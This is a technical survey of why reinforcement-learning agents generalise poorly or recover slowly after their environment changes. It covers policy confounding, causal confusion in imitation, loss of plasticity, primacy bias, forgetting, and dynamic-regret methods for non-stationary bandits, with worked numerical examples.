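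To check that PPO had stopped using the signal in the T-Maze, Suau and colleagues gave its network the same stack of observations twice, once with the colour of the signal switched, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, switching the signal had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the green goal. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared, while the effect in the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal at the end of the maze and then lost that ability.

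PPO and DQN differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show that the training data made the difference. Varying the size of DQN's replay buffer tests this more directly. DQN did well in the altered T-Maze with a buffer of 100,000 transitions, but its performance declined when the buffer held only the last 10,000. The agents stopped exploring after 20,000 steps, so the smaller buffer has lost its last exploratory transitions by step 30,000, whereas the larger one keeps some until step 120,000. If this explanation is right, a large buffer delays the problem, and an agent that trained for long enough without exploring could still form the habit. Old transitions also slow the agent's recovery if the dynamics really change.

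Continued exploration also helped. DQN with the small buffer still generalized when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time. For PPO, Suau and colleagues added noise to the environment by replacing the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. With this noise, PPO's performance in the altered T-Maze no longer declined. Noise helped in Diversion too, but was not enough in Key2Door.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggests why, with a numerical analysis of a later version of the corridor. An agent that moves completely at random has the key in 83.2% of its visits to the cell beside the door. If it moves correctly 90% of the time, which is about what happens when 20% of its actions are random and it has two possible moves, it has the key in 99.9% of those visits. To arrive without the key, it would have to miss the key and then travel the whole corridor, and noise rarely causes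 that. Random actions help only if they lead to situations that break the correlation.

Suau and colleagues point out that too much noise changes which policy is best, and that a safety-critical system may not be free to explore. They also say that they have no complete solution and that the extent of policy confounding in realistic settings is beyond the scope of their work. They designed the three grid worlds to make the problem visible.

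### A second explanation for PPO's failure

*Bad Habits* attributes PPO's failure mainly to on-policy learning, since PPO discards its older experience. Suau's later paper adds another cause, the way PPO scales its updates. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out. The measure can be the action-value Q(s,a) or the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better the action was than average in that situation.

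In the later Key2Door, the agent can see whether it has the key. Suppose its network has so far taken only location into account, and the agent moves at random. In the cell beside the door, moving right has a value of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. An update based on these values makes moving right more likely when the agent has the key and changes nothing when it doesn't, so no update directly discourages the agent from moving right without the key.

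The average value of the cell is about 0.695. Subtracting it gives an advantage of 0.305 for moving right with the key and −0.695 for moving right without it. The rare failure now reduces the probability of moving right, and each failure counts more than twice as much as a success. Once the agent moves correctly 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994, so a success hardly changes the policy but a rare failure still changes it a lot.

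PPO normally uses advantages, so it should have had this protection in the earlier experiments. Suau suspects that normalising the advantages removed it. Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so a batch that contains only habitual successes, with advantages close to zero, produces updates as large as any other batch.

The experiments support this explanation. In all three grid worlds, PPO agents that used advantages did well in both the training and the altered environments, while those that used action-values did badly in the altered ones. Rescaling the advantages in Key2Door made agents do badly in the altered environment too. Larger batches helped the action-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion, because they are more likely to include a rare failure, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

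The scaling may not work only in the way Suau describes. In the T-Maze, agents trained on action-values settled on one route for each signal, while agents trained on advantages kept using a variety of routes. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from more varied experience. Either way, the result weakens the simple claim that on-policy learning is to blame. Suau tested only the same three grid worlds and drew no conclusions about more complex environments.

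### Timers, memorized actions and body posture

Researchers had reported similar failures in larger environments before there was a theory of them. For example, Song and colleagues trained Sonic agents on the scoreboard alone, but its timer was a useful guide only while the agents repeated the same actions. Suau and colleagues show the same problem in a simpler setting, a grid world with a visible step counter. Under a fixed policy, the step number alone is π-Markov, even though no minimal Markov representation includes it. Policy confounding can therefore make an agent rely on a useless variable as well as drop a necessary one.

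An agent can even score well without using observations. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, an algorithm for Atari games that records the sequences of actions it has tried and replays the best one, with occasional random changes. In the deterministic version of the games, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice DQN's scores of 3,501 and 673. The researchers then added sticky actions, where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action. The Brute's scores fell to 308 and 148, while DQN's were 3,123 and 687.

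The researchers designed the Brute to exploit determinism, so its collapse doesn't show that ordinary agents memorize their actions. DQN's scores held steady, but its agents were trained and scored under the same conditions. This shows that DQN can learn a robust policy when trained with noise, but not that an agent trained without noise would cope with it. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which the paper reproduces, gives better evidence on this. Game-playing networks that had memorized action sequences did significantly worse under mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust.

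Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested agents on simulated walking robots without changing the environment. One trained agent walked for a while, and then a second, separately trained agent took over from that position. The researchers trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four robots and used positions only from the most successful runs. The table shows how often the robot fell, first when agents continued from their own positions and then when they took over from another agent of the same type.

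| Robot | PPO, own positions | PPO, another PPO agent's positions | SAC, own positions | SAC, another SAC agent's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Each agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a different posture. An agent that took over from another first had to correct the posture to its own, and it often fell. Posture mattered much less for the four-legged Ant, which is hard to tip over. SAC did better than PPO, which Lan and colleagues attribute to SAC's reward for randomness, but it still failed often, so learning from a replay buffer does not fully protect an agent.

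Suau and colleagues regard these results as a simple form of policy confounding. The relay test cannot establish that, since an agent might also fail only because it has never practised from the new posture. Switching the signal in the T-Maze showed which variable the agent had stopped using, but the relay test has no equivalent. Under both explanations, however, the cause is a narrow range of experience, and the same remedy helped. When Lan and colleagues restarted SAC from its own old positions during training, its failure rate fell by more than two thirds in most settings.

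Narrow experience also affects agents that plan ahead. MuZero learns a model of its environment and uses it to search for good actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) finds that the model predicts poorly for unseen policies, which limits how much planning can improve the policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions that its current policy is already likely to choose, and the model is more accurate for those actions. This makes planning more reliable, but it also keeps the agent's behaviour close to its current policy.

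Direct tests of policy confounding seem to have been limited to grid worlds, and the newer evidence from larger systems is indirect. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) starts with robot policies that can complete a task by two routes, trains them further by reward, and then makes the higher-reward route unavailable. It reports that keeping several strategies helps the robot complete the task. However, a policy trained only to maximize reward might fail this test because it has lost the ability to use the other route, not because it relies on a false correlation. The result therefore supports keeping behaviour varied but provides little evidence about confounding.

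*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained language-model agents to answer questions by searching in fictional worlds. In one type of world, an agent could skip the intermediate steps by entering the whole question as a single search. On real questions, it usually still searched for the whole question at once, and when that failed, it almost always just rephrased the question. An agent trained without this shortcut broke the question into parts and found the right answer more often. The training questions made the shortcut possible, so this case is closer to the lamp example than to the T-Maze.

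### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Past behaviour can also mislead an agent that learns by copying someone else. In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, usually without reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of how this can fail. A light on a car's dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that causes the light to come on.

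Suppose a recording has 400 frames, the driver brakes for 20 of them in a row, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A network that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is right in 99.5% of frames. But when the network drives the car itself, the light is off at the start, so it never brakes and the light never comes on.

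In these recordings, the probability of braking is 0.95 when the light is on. If someone switched the light on from outside, the driver would ignore it, and the probability would be 0.05, the overall rate in the recordings. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* writes this as P(Brake | do(BrakeLight = 1)) = P(Brake). The confounder is the previous moment, because what the driver saw and did at that moment influences both the light and the next action.

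An agent trained by reward would probably soon stop relying on the brake light, because if it waited for the light before braking, it would hit something and lose reward. An imitator gets no such correction, because the expert does all the driving during training. Reward training doesn't remove the T-Maze shortcut, because an agent that uses it still earns the full reward as long as it keeps to its usual routes. Causal confusion can therefore cause a failure as soon as the imitator takes control, while policy confounding causes none until something pushes the agent off those routes.

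De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. The comparison networks received random noise instead or, in the games, the original picture. The networks with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison networks, or never did, even though their errors on held-out recordings were close to zero. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison network but scored lower when it played.

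The researchers added the misleading input themselves in these tests, but they also cite driving results from Wang and colleagues in which it arose naturally. A network that received the car's recent positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without them. But when driving, the network with this history covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This fits causal confusion, because recent positions reveal recent actions. The driving results are weaker evidence than the tests with added inputs, since a longer history also gives a network other ways to overfit.

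Researchers can detect this error from the rewards of relatively few episodes. De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could work with any subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets, and recorded the total reward for each episode. On the two control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to identify the right inputs and exclude the previous action. The method needs inputs that represent separate things, so for the Atari games they first had to convert each picture into a short list of variables.

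An agent needs to act in the environment itself during training, because recorded data is not enough even when it includes rewards. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) studies agents that learn visual control tasks from data they did not collect. A poor action takes such an agent into a state it has not seen, where its learned model of the environment is inaccurate. Its policy depends on that model, so the agent chooses another poor action and moves further from familiar states. It has no experience of correcting its own mistakes, and even if it returns to a familiar state by accident, it may not act reliably there.

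Causal confusion is still a practical problem in robotics. *BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, because adding past observations often makes imitation worse. This keeps the policy from copying past actions, but it also leaves the robot without memory, which some tasks require. *BPP* instead gives the policy a few selected frames from the past.

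The background in the demonstrations can cause a related error. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot arm learned two ways to take books from a shelf, each shown more often with a different background colour. With a white background, the robot often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was lying on top, causing the top book to fall. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

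Language-model agents that learn from recordings can rely just as heavily on the form of an action. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) trained agents on recorded runs and then renamed some of the available commands. In an online shopping task where "click" became "press", the trained agents kept using "click", although the instructions allowed only "find" and "press". In a household task, they kept using an old navigation command even after repeated messages that it was invalid. Models without this training almost never used the old commands.

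## Why a learning agent recovers slowly after its environment changes

Developers often freeze an agent's policy after training. If the environment then changes, the agent keeps following the same policy, whatever the results. An agent that keeps learning can adjust, but it may take far longer than the size of the change suggests. Much of the delay follows from simple arithmetic, and neural networks add to it.

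### What a small change can cost a fixed policy

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R and stay the same, while the dynamics shift by at most e in total variation. This means that for any state and action, at most a fraction e of the probability moves from some next states to others. The value of a fixed policy then changes by at most

γeR / (1 − γ)²

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with an extra term for changes in the rewards.

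The derivation looks one step ahead. Let D be the largest change in value in any state. The first reward is the same as before. The agent then lands in a different state at most a fraction e of the time, and because every state is worth between 0 and R/(1 − γ), this costs at most eR/(1 − γ). Wherever it lands, the value of that state may itself have changed by up to D. Both losses lie one step in the future, so γ multiplies them:

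D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD

Solving for D gives the bound. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 99, and the highest possible value is 100. A one-percentage-point shift in the dynamics could apparently eliminate almost all the reward the policy earns.

The true worst case is about half of that. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out, the derivation lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step without limit. After 200 steps, 200% of it would be in the wrong place. In fact, at least (1 − e)^t of the probability is still where it was after t steps, which is 13% after 200. Counting it this way gives a bound that some environments actually reach:

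R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e))

Lobel and Parr give an example with two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the first and nothing in the second, and at first it never leaves the state it is in. After the change, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving from the first state to the second, where it stays. With a discount factor of 0.99, this lowers the expected discounted reward from the first state by about 49.7, from 100. The drop is large because that discount factor gives substantial weight to about the next 100 steps, and the 1% risk applies at each of them.

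If the agent could return from the second state after one step, the same 1% shift would lower the value from 100 to only about 99. The bound therefore matters mainly for irreversible mishaps on the agent's usual path, and most shifts of this size lower the value far less.

A fall in value also doesn't show that the agent is acting badly. In the two-state example, no policy could do better. Dynamic regret is the loss an agent could avoid by changing its policy. Lobel and Parr show that, for a policy that was optimal before the change, this regret is at most twice the change in value. In the example, that bound is 99.5 out of 100, so it guarantees almost nothing, and the agent has to find out from experience whether it should act differently.

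### How long an estimate takes to change

Suppose a taxi can wait in district A, where it finds a passenger on 95% of its visits, or in district B, where it finds one on 80%. Each passenger is worth a reward of 1. A station in A then closes, and the success rate there drops to 50%. The taxi should move to B, but it will do so only when its estimate for A falls below 0.80. A long history slows this fall if the estimate is a plain average, but not if it uses a constant step size. Ignoring random variation, an average over 10,000 past visits needs about 5,000 more visits to A to fall to 0.80, since (10,000 × 0.95 + 5,000 × 0.50) / 15,000 = 0.80. With a constant step size of 0.01, the gap between the estimate and the new success rate shrinks by 1% per visit, so 41 visits are enough: 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.99⁴¹ ≈ 0.798.

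A replay buffer can be much slower than either. Suppose the taxi fits its estimate to a full buffer of a million visits to A, sampled uniformly. The estimate approaches the average of the buffer, so a third of the contents must be new:

(2/3) × 0.95 + (1/3) × 0.50 = 0.80

Recovery takes about 333,000 visits. To shorten it, the replay buffer has to be smaller or the sampling has to favour recent data. A higher learning rate would not help, because it only brings the estimate closer to the average of the buffer's data, which is out of date.

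After the change, the taxi earns 0.30 less on average from each visit to A than it would from a visit to B. The total regret is about 12 with the constant step size, 1,500 with the plain average and 100,000 with the buffer.

With a step size of 0.1, four visits would be enough, but the estimate would be noisier. The standard deviation of B's estimated success rate would be about 0.09 instead of 0.03, so the taxi would sometimes choose B even if nothing had changed. The best step size depends on how often the environment changes, which the agent usually doesn't know.

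### Decayed exploration and stale replay data

The taxi's rewards fall when district A gets worse, but they don't change when B gets better unless the taxi goes there. Suppose A stays at 0.95 while B improves from 0.80 to 1.00. With a step size of 0.01, the taxi must visit B 138 times before its estimate for B rises above 0.95. If it picks a district at random on 10% of its trips, it goes to B on 5% of them and needs about 2,760 trips. If it explores on 1% of trips, it needs 27,600, and if it never explores, it stays in A forever. Many agents, including DQN in its usual form, explore a lot at first and then take fewer random actions, but this makes sense only if there is nothing new to discover later.

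Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much old data and decayed exploration matter. Their agents moved through a grid world and earned +1 for collecting a green item and −1 for a red one. Over two million steps, the researchers repeatedly swapped the rewards, either abruptly or gradually, completing each swap every million steps or every 100,000. DQN failed under all four schedules. PPO adapted well when the change was slow and gradual, and had the most difficulty with abrupt swaps every 100,000 steps.

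The researchers then changed DQN piece by piece. With a smaller replay buffer and a new round of exploration at the moment of the change, it recovered from an abrupt reversal after a million steps. A very small buffer also hurt performance, so the right size depends on how often the environment changes. Replaying surprising transitions more often rarely helped when the environment changed, and choosing actions with probabilities that depend on their estimated values was no better than DQN's usual exploration. A version of Q-learning that rewards randomness did somewhat better after changes in the observations but didn't reach PPO's level. The researchers could time the new exploration because they knew when the change would happen. An agent without that knowledge would first have to detect the change.

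Steinparz and colleagues found that PPO adapted faster than DQN with common settings, and conclude that policy-gradient methods adapt faster than Q-learning. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they compared only one algorithm of each kind, mostly in variants of a single environment and with five runs each. Their fix for DQN also shows that much of its failure came from its exploration schedule and replay buffer, neither of which Q-learning requires in that form.

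A large buffer protected DQN from policy confounding in the T-Maze, but here it did harm because it kept rewards that no longer applied. Ideally, an agent would keep the old transitions that are still true and discard the rest, but a rule based on age can't separate the two.

Fresh data alone was not always enough for PPO either. When the researchers swapped the colours of the background and the items, PPO failed, although it learned the new colours easily if it trained only on them. It recovered after the researchers added a reward for visiting situations that it predicted badly. PPO's policy is partly random, but evidently not random enough to find out what the new colours meant.

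### Loss of plasticity

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for moving forwards. Every two million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to adjust how it walked. On average over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Having the latest data was not enough, because the network had become less able to learn from it.

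An agent that walks badly also collects uninformative data, so it may learn little even if nothing is wrong with its network. Because this effect is hard to separate from a problem in the network itself, Dohare and colleagues also tested networks on image recognition, where the researchers choose the data. They gave a network a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder. The network classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network with no hidden layers, or worse.

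Researchers found that in networks that had lost plasticity, the weights had grown, the units had become more alike, and many units had stopped responding. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes its weights so much that the input is negative for every example, the output is always zero. Small changes to the weights then have no effect on the error, so gradient descent stops updating them. In one sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, up to a quarter of the units stopped responding in this way.

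The optimizer can make the problem worse by taking oversized steps just after the environment changes. PPO usually uses Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second the last 1,000. Suppose a gradient has long been steady at 0.01, so the ratio is 1, and a change in the environment raises the gradient to 1. Ten steps later, the first average has reached about 0.65, while the square root of the second is only about 0.10. The ratio is then about 6.5, which makes the update 6.5 times its usual size. If both averages covered the same number of steps, the ratio couldn't exceed 1.

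Dohare and colleagues, who credit Lyle and colleagues with identifying this problem, matched the two averages. PPO then did much better but still declined after the first two changes in friction, so oversized updates were only part of the cause. Their main remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a very small share of the network's units, the least useful ones, to random starting weights. In an image-recognition network, this replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it preserved most or all of the robot's ability to adapt. A strong penalty on its own also prevented the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the robot never learned to walk as well as it could.

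The robot failed even when friction stayed constant. PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Experiments on these robots typically stop at about three million steps, which would explain why researchers had rarely seen this collapse.

Loss of plasticity builds up over many changes or very long training, so these findings don't mean that one structural break is enough to make a network unable to learn. In another test, the researchers gave a network five new classes of image at a time. It did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes until it had 40 classes, but with all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. Stale data and decayed exploration, however, can delay recovery after even the first change.

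### Early data that leaves a lasting mark

A network can also be hard to retrain because of what it learned at the beginning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a SAC agent collect 100 data points on a simulated running task, then updated it on them 100,000 times. They then returned to normal training, with one update per step, but the agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

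Nobody would train an agent that way in practice, but an agent trained with a milder version, nine updates per step, also performed badly. The researchers then gave the failing agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

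Uniform sampling from a growing buffer contributes to this, because early transitions are available for longer. Suppose an agent draws one transition from its buffer after each of a million steps. On average, it will draw the 100th transition about 9.2 times and the 500,000th about 0.7 times, since the expected number of draws is roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000,000 divided by the transition's position. Making several updates per step multiplies both numbers. By the time useful data arrives, the network may have closely fitted a few poor early attempts.

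To address this, Nikishin and colleagues reset some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals and kept the buffer. The table's scores are means over the middle half of the results, and each algorithm is scored on its own scale.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 |

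The gains from resetting the network range from 26% to 34%, although the confidence intervals overlap for SAC. All of these environments were stationary, so the results show that a network can get stuck, but not that resets help after a structural break. The researchers found that emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, because the buffer lets the reset network relearn quickly. After a break, however, the network would relearn the old regime from that buffer. PPO has no large buffer to relearn from, and Dohare and colleagues note that a full reset would make such an agent start over.

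Even after a network learns the new data, traces of the old data can remain. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue that this can happen even in a fixed environment, because an agent's improvement changes both its data and the values its network is trained to estimate.

To isolate the effect, researchers trained a network to classify images for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the data in one of three ways: they started with a small part of the images and gradually added the rest, replaced the labels with wrong ones and corrected them over time, or used wrong labels that also changed after every pass. They used the complete, correct data for the last 1,500 passes. The network was almost as accurate on the training images as one that had seen correct data throughout,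 but its accuracy on new images was clearly lower and had stopped improving.

Igl and colleagues suggest that a network tends to reuse features it has already learned if they are somewhat useful, and so never learns better ones. They tested this by training networks first on fixed, partly wrong data and then on correct data. The final network was markedly worse than normal when the features from the first phase were moderately useful, giving about 60% accuracy on the real task, but hardly worse when they were nearly useless, giving about 30%. This also counts against dead units as the main cause here, because if they were, the worst early data should have done the most harm.

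A shortcut can be a moderately useful feature of this kind. If the accuracy of the lamp in the earlier example fell from 95% to 70%, this account predicts that a network would keep using it in part, and that it would be more likely to learn something else if the lamp became pure noise. Igl and colleagues did not test shortcuts, so this is an extrapolation from their result.

Their remedy for agents is to periodically train a fresh network to imitate the current one, then continue with the copy. The copy learns the same behaviour from more stable data, so it need not learn the old features. This improved PPO in a maze of connected rooms and on unseen levels of several video games. In Climber, one of the games, the score rose on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as the explanation predicts. This evidence is less direct than the image experiments because, as the researchers acknowledge,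 training a fresh network to imitate another can improve accuracy on new data even when the training data never changed. Part of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with changing data.

### Forgetting a regime that returns

An agent that adapts quickly to a change overwrites its old estimates, so it has to relearn them if the old conditions return. Suppose the station in district A reopens and the success rate there returns to 95%. If the taxi kept exploring while the station was closed, its estimate for A will have fallen to 0.50, which was accurate during the closure. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate takes 110 visits to rise back above 0.80. The taxi goes to A on only 5% of its trips, so this takes about 2,200 trips.

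In a table, the estimate for A changes only when the taxi visits A. In a neural network, learning about one situation can also change the estimates for others. Suppose a network computes the value of waiting at the airport as w₀ in quiet hours and w₀ + w₁ in rush hour. It has learned w₀ = 4 and w₁ = 6, so its estimates are 4 and 10. During a long quiet period, the true value for quiet hours falls from 4 to 2, and the network lowers w₀ to 2. Because both estimates use w₀, the rush-hour estimate falls to 8, even though the taxi has not driven in rush hour and the true value there is still 10.

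Dohare and colleagues saw forgetting in a robot trained with constant friction. The robot had walked well before its performance collapsed, so it must have forgotten a good policy. It had also lost plasticity, since it never learned to walk well again. Continual backpropagation addresses only the loss of plasticity, because it measures a unit's usefulness from current data and may reset a unit that was needed in a past regime.

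Steinparz and colleagues found no forgetting in their colour-swap experiment. PPO failed under the new colours but performed well again as soon as the original colours returned. Since PPO never learned to act well under the new colours, training on them may have overwritten little of what it had learned under the old ones. In the experiments with reversed rewards, however, the same green item required opposite behaviour in the two regimes. An agent that keeps only one policy and cannot tell the regimes apart must overwrite one behaviour to learn the other.

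### When more adaptation makes things worse

*When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (Li, 2026) suggests, based on a simulation of satellite communications, that an agent can perform worse if it adjusts as fast and as often as it can. Li used PPO to divide bandwidth between the 19 beams of a satellite. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms, including the data rate, outages and a penalty for switching. A separate program adjusted the weights when the pattern of demand changed, for example from city traffic to a disaster zone. Each adjustment changed PPO's reward function.

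| Demand | How the program set the reward weights | Changes of weights | Data rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Fixed | 0 | 330.7 ± 42.1 |
| Familiar | Adjusted by a small neural network | 5 | 357.9 ± 47.2 |
| New | Nearly constant | about 6 | 342.1 |
| New | Closely matched to each type of demand | 1,260 in 250,000 steps | 103.3 ± 96.8 |

Li's explanation is that PPO has to estimate the value of each state, which requires rewards to stay roughly the same for thousands of steps. The weights changed about every 198 steps, so its estimates were always out of date. PPO's value network has to adjust after each change, even though PPO has no replay buffer of outdated experience.

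On familiar demand patterns, PPO did at least as well with five changes of weights as with none, so adaptation in itself was not harmful. The comparison on new patterns does not isolate the effect of frequent changes, because the two programs also chose different weights and Li does not report a run that held the closely matched weights constant. When Li limited the changes to one per 1,000 steps and made them gradual, the data rate was 34.7 Mbps, compared with 82.6 without the limit. Slowing the changes should have helped if their frequency were the main problem. Li takes this to mean that any change of weights disrupts PPO, but the weights themselves may have been at fault. The results come from a single simulator with three to eight runs per setting, and Li does not state the spread for the figure of 342.1.

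In *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that forecasts how its action-values will change and updates its policy in advance. For example, a recommender system may predict that a user will switch from one product to another, but not when. It loses reward if it changes its recommendations too early or too late. Further updates can't remove this uncertainty, because past data doesn't show when the user will switch.

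Lee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the dynamic regret of such an agent and show that the bound is smaller if the agent alternates between updating its policy and holding it fixed. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee lower regret, but in three simulated environments, agents that paused their updates earned more reward than agents that updated continuously.

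## Detecting a change and forgetting old data

An agent that recovers slowly from a change is often still learning from data that no longer describe its environment. To avoid this, it can either discard old data at a steady rate, whether or not anything has changed, or keep all its data until it has evidence of a change, then discard them and start again.

### Dynamic regret and its limits

Let f_t(π) be the expected reward of policy π at step t, and f_t* the expected reward of the best policy for that step. If the agent uses policy π_t at step t, its dynamic regret over T steps is

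Σ_t [ f_t* − f_t(π_t) ]

With rewards between 0 and 1, this sum is at most T. An agent keeps up with its environment only if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per step shrinks.

Much of the theory concerns bandits, which are reinforcement-learning problems with a single state. The agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and no choice affects later ones. The taxi that chooses between districts A and B faces a bandit problem.

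In an unchanging bandit, the best achievable worst-case regret over n steps is about √n. If S structural breaks divide T steps into regimes of about T/S steps each, an agent that restarts at each break has regret of about √(T/S) per regime, or √(ST) in total.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) model drift in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* by limiting the total change to a variation budget V. The total change is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any arm's expected reward at that step. A fall from 0.95 to 0.50 in district A adds 0.45 to this total, whether it happens overnight or over a year. The best achievable worst-case regret over T steps is then about V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

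Suppose T is 1,000,000, and ignore constants, logarithms and the number of arms. The regret is then about 3,200 for ten breaks and about 21,500 for a variation budget of 10. The second figure is higher because the assumption is weaker. A budget of 10 allows ten breaks of the largest possible size, but also a tiny change at every step. With a change at every step, S is close to T and √(ST) is no better than the trivial limit. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, therefore aim for whichever rate is lower.

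Both rates assume that the changes do not depend on what the agent does. The average loss approaches zero only if changes become rarer or smaller over time. Under steady drift, V grows in proportion to T, and so does V^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so no method can reduce the average loss to zero.

Some changes don't affect which action is best, so the agent shouldn't count them. If A falls from 0.95 to 0.85 while B stays at 0.80, the taxi should still go to A. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) presents a bandit method with a near-optimal regret rate, where the only changes counted are those in which arm is best. The agent doesn't need to know the number of these changes in advance.

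### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Discounting multiplies the weight of every past reward by the same factor at each new observation. With a factor of 0.99, a reward from 100 observations ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. A constant step size of 0.01 has the same effect.

A sliding window gives full weight to the last W observations and none to the rest. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) describes how this works in upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm. The agent tries each arm once, then always picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward inside the window and an uncertainty bonus, which is larger when the arm has fewer recent tries. When the agent neglects an arm, the old tries leave the window, the bonus rises, and the agent tries the arm again, so exploration doesn't fade out permanently.

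With scheduled restarts, the agent erases what it has learned every H steps. Over a run of T steps, it relearns T/H times and loses about √H in reward each time, or T/√H in total. Its estimates also go out of date by at most the variation since the last restart, which loses up to about H × V in reward over the whole run, where V is the total variation. The two losses are equal when H = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For a million steps and a variation of 10, the agent should restart about every 2,150 steps.

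*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) proves that periodic resets, windows and discounting all reach this rate in bandits. But the best H depends on V, which the agent usually doesn't know. A fixed schedule is also wasteful when breaks are rare. An agent that restarts every 2,150 steps relearns about 460 times in a million steps, even if only ten breaks occur. According to Wei and Luo, forgetting at a fixed rate achieves at best S^(1/3) × T^(2/3) in problems beyond simple bandits, even if the agent knows S. For ten breaks in a million steps, this is 21,500 instead of 3,200.

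An agent that knows how fast its environment can drift doesn't have to discard old data. In *When Should a Robot Replan?*, Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues (2026) keep all their data and limit how far the estimates may move between steps. If a probability was 0.80 a hundred steps ago and can change by at most 0.001 per step, it must now be between 0.70 and 0.90. Their robot can make only a limited number of updates, so it updates when its expected loss from the old plan is high, and a pacing rule keeps it from waiting too long. In a simulated Mars rover task and with a small drone, this worked better than other schedules with the same number of updates. However, the method needs a valid limit on drift, which an unexpected structural break would violate.

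### Why windows are harder in MDPs

In a bandit problem, a window averages each arm's recent rewards. In an MDP, the agent also has to estimate where its actions lead, and a window can combine observations from different times into a model that never matched the environment.

Suppose two bridges connect two halves of a city, and exactly one is open each day. The taxi happened to try each bridge only on days when that bridge was closed. Its window covers all these days, so in its data neither bridge can be crossed, even though the taxi could have used the other bridge on any of those days.

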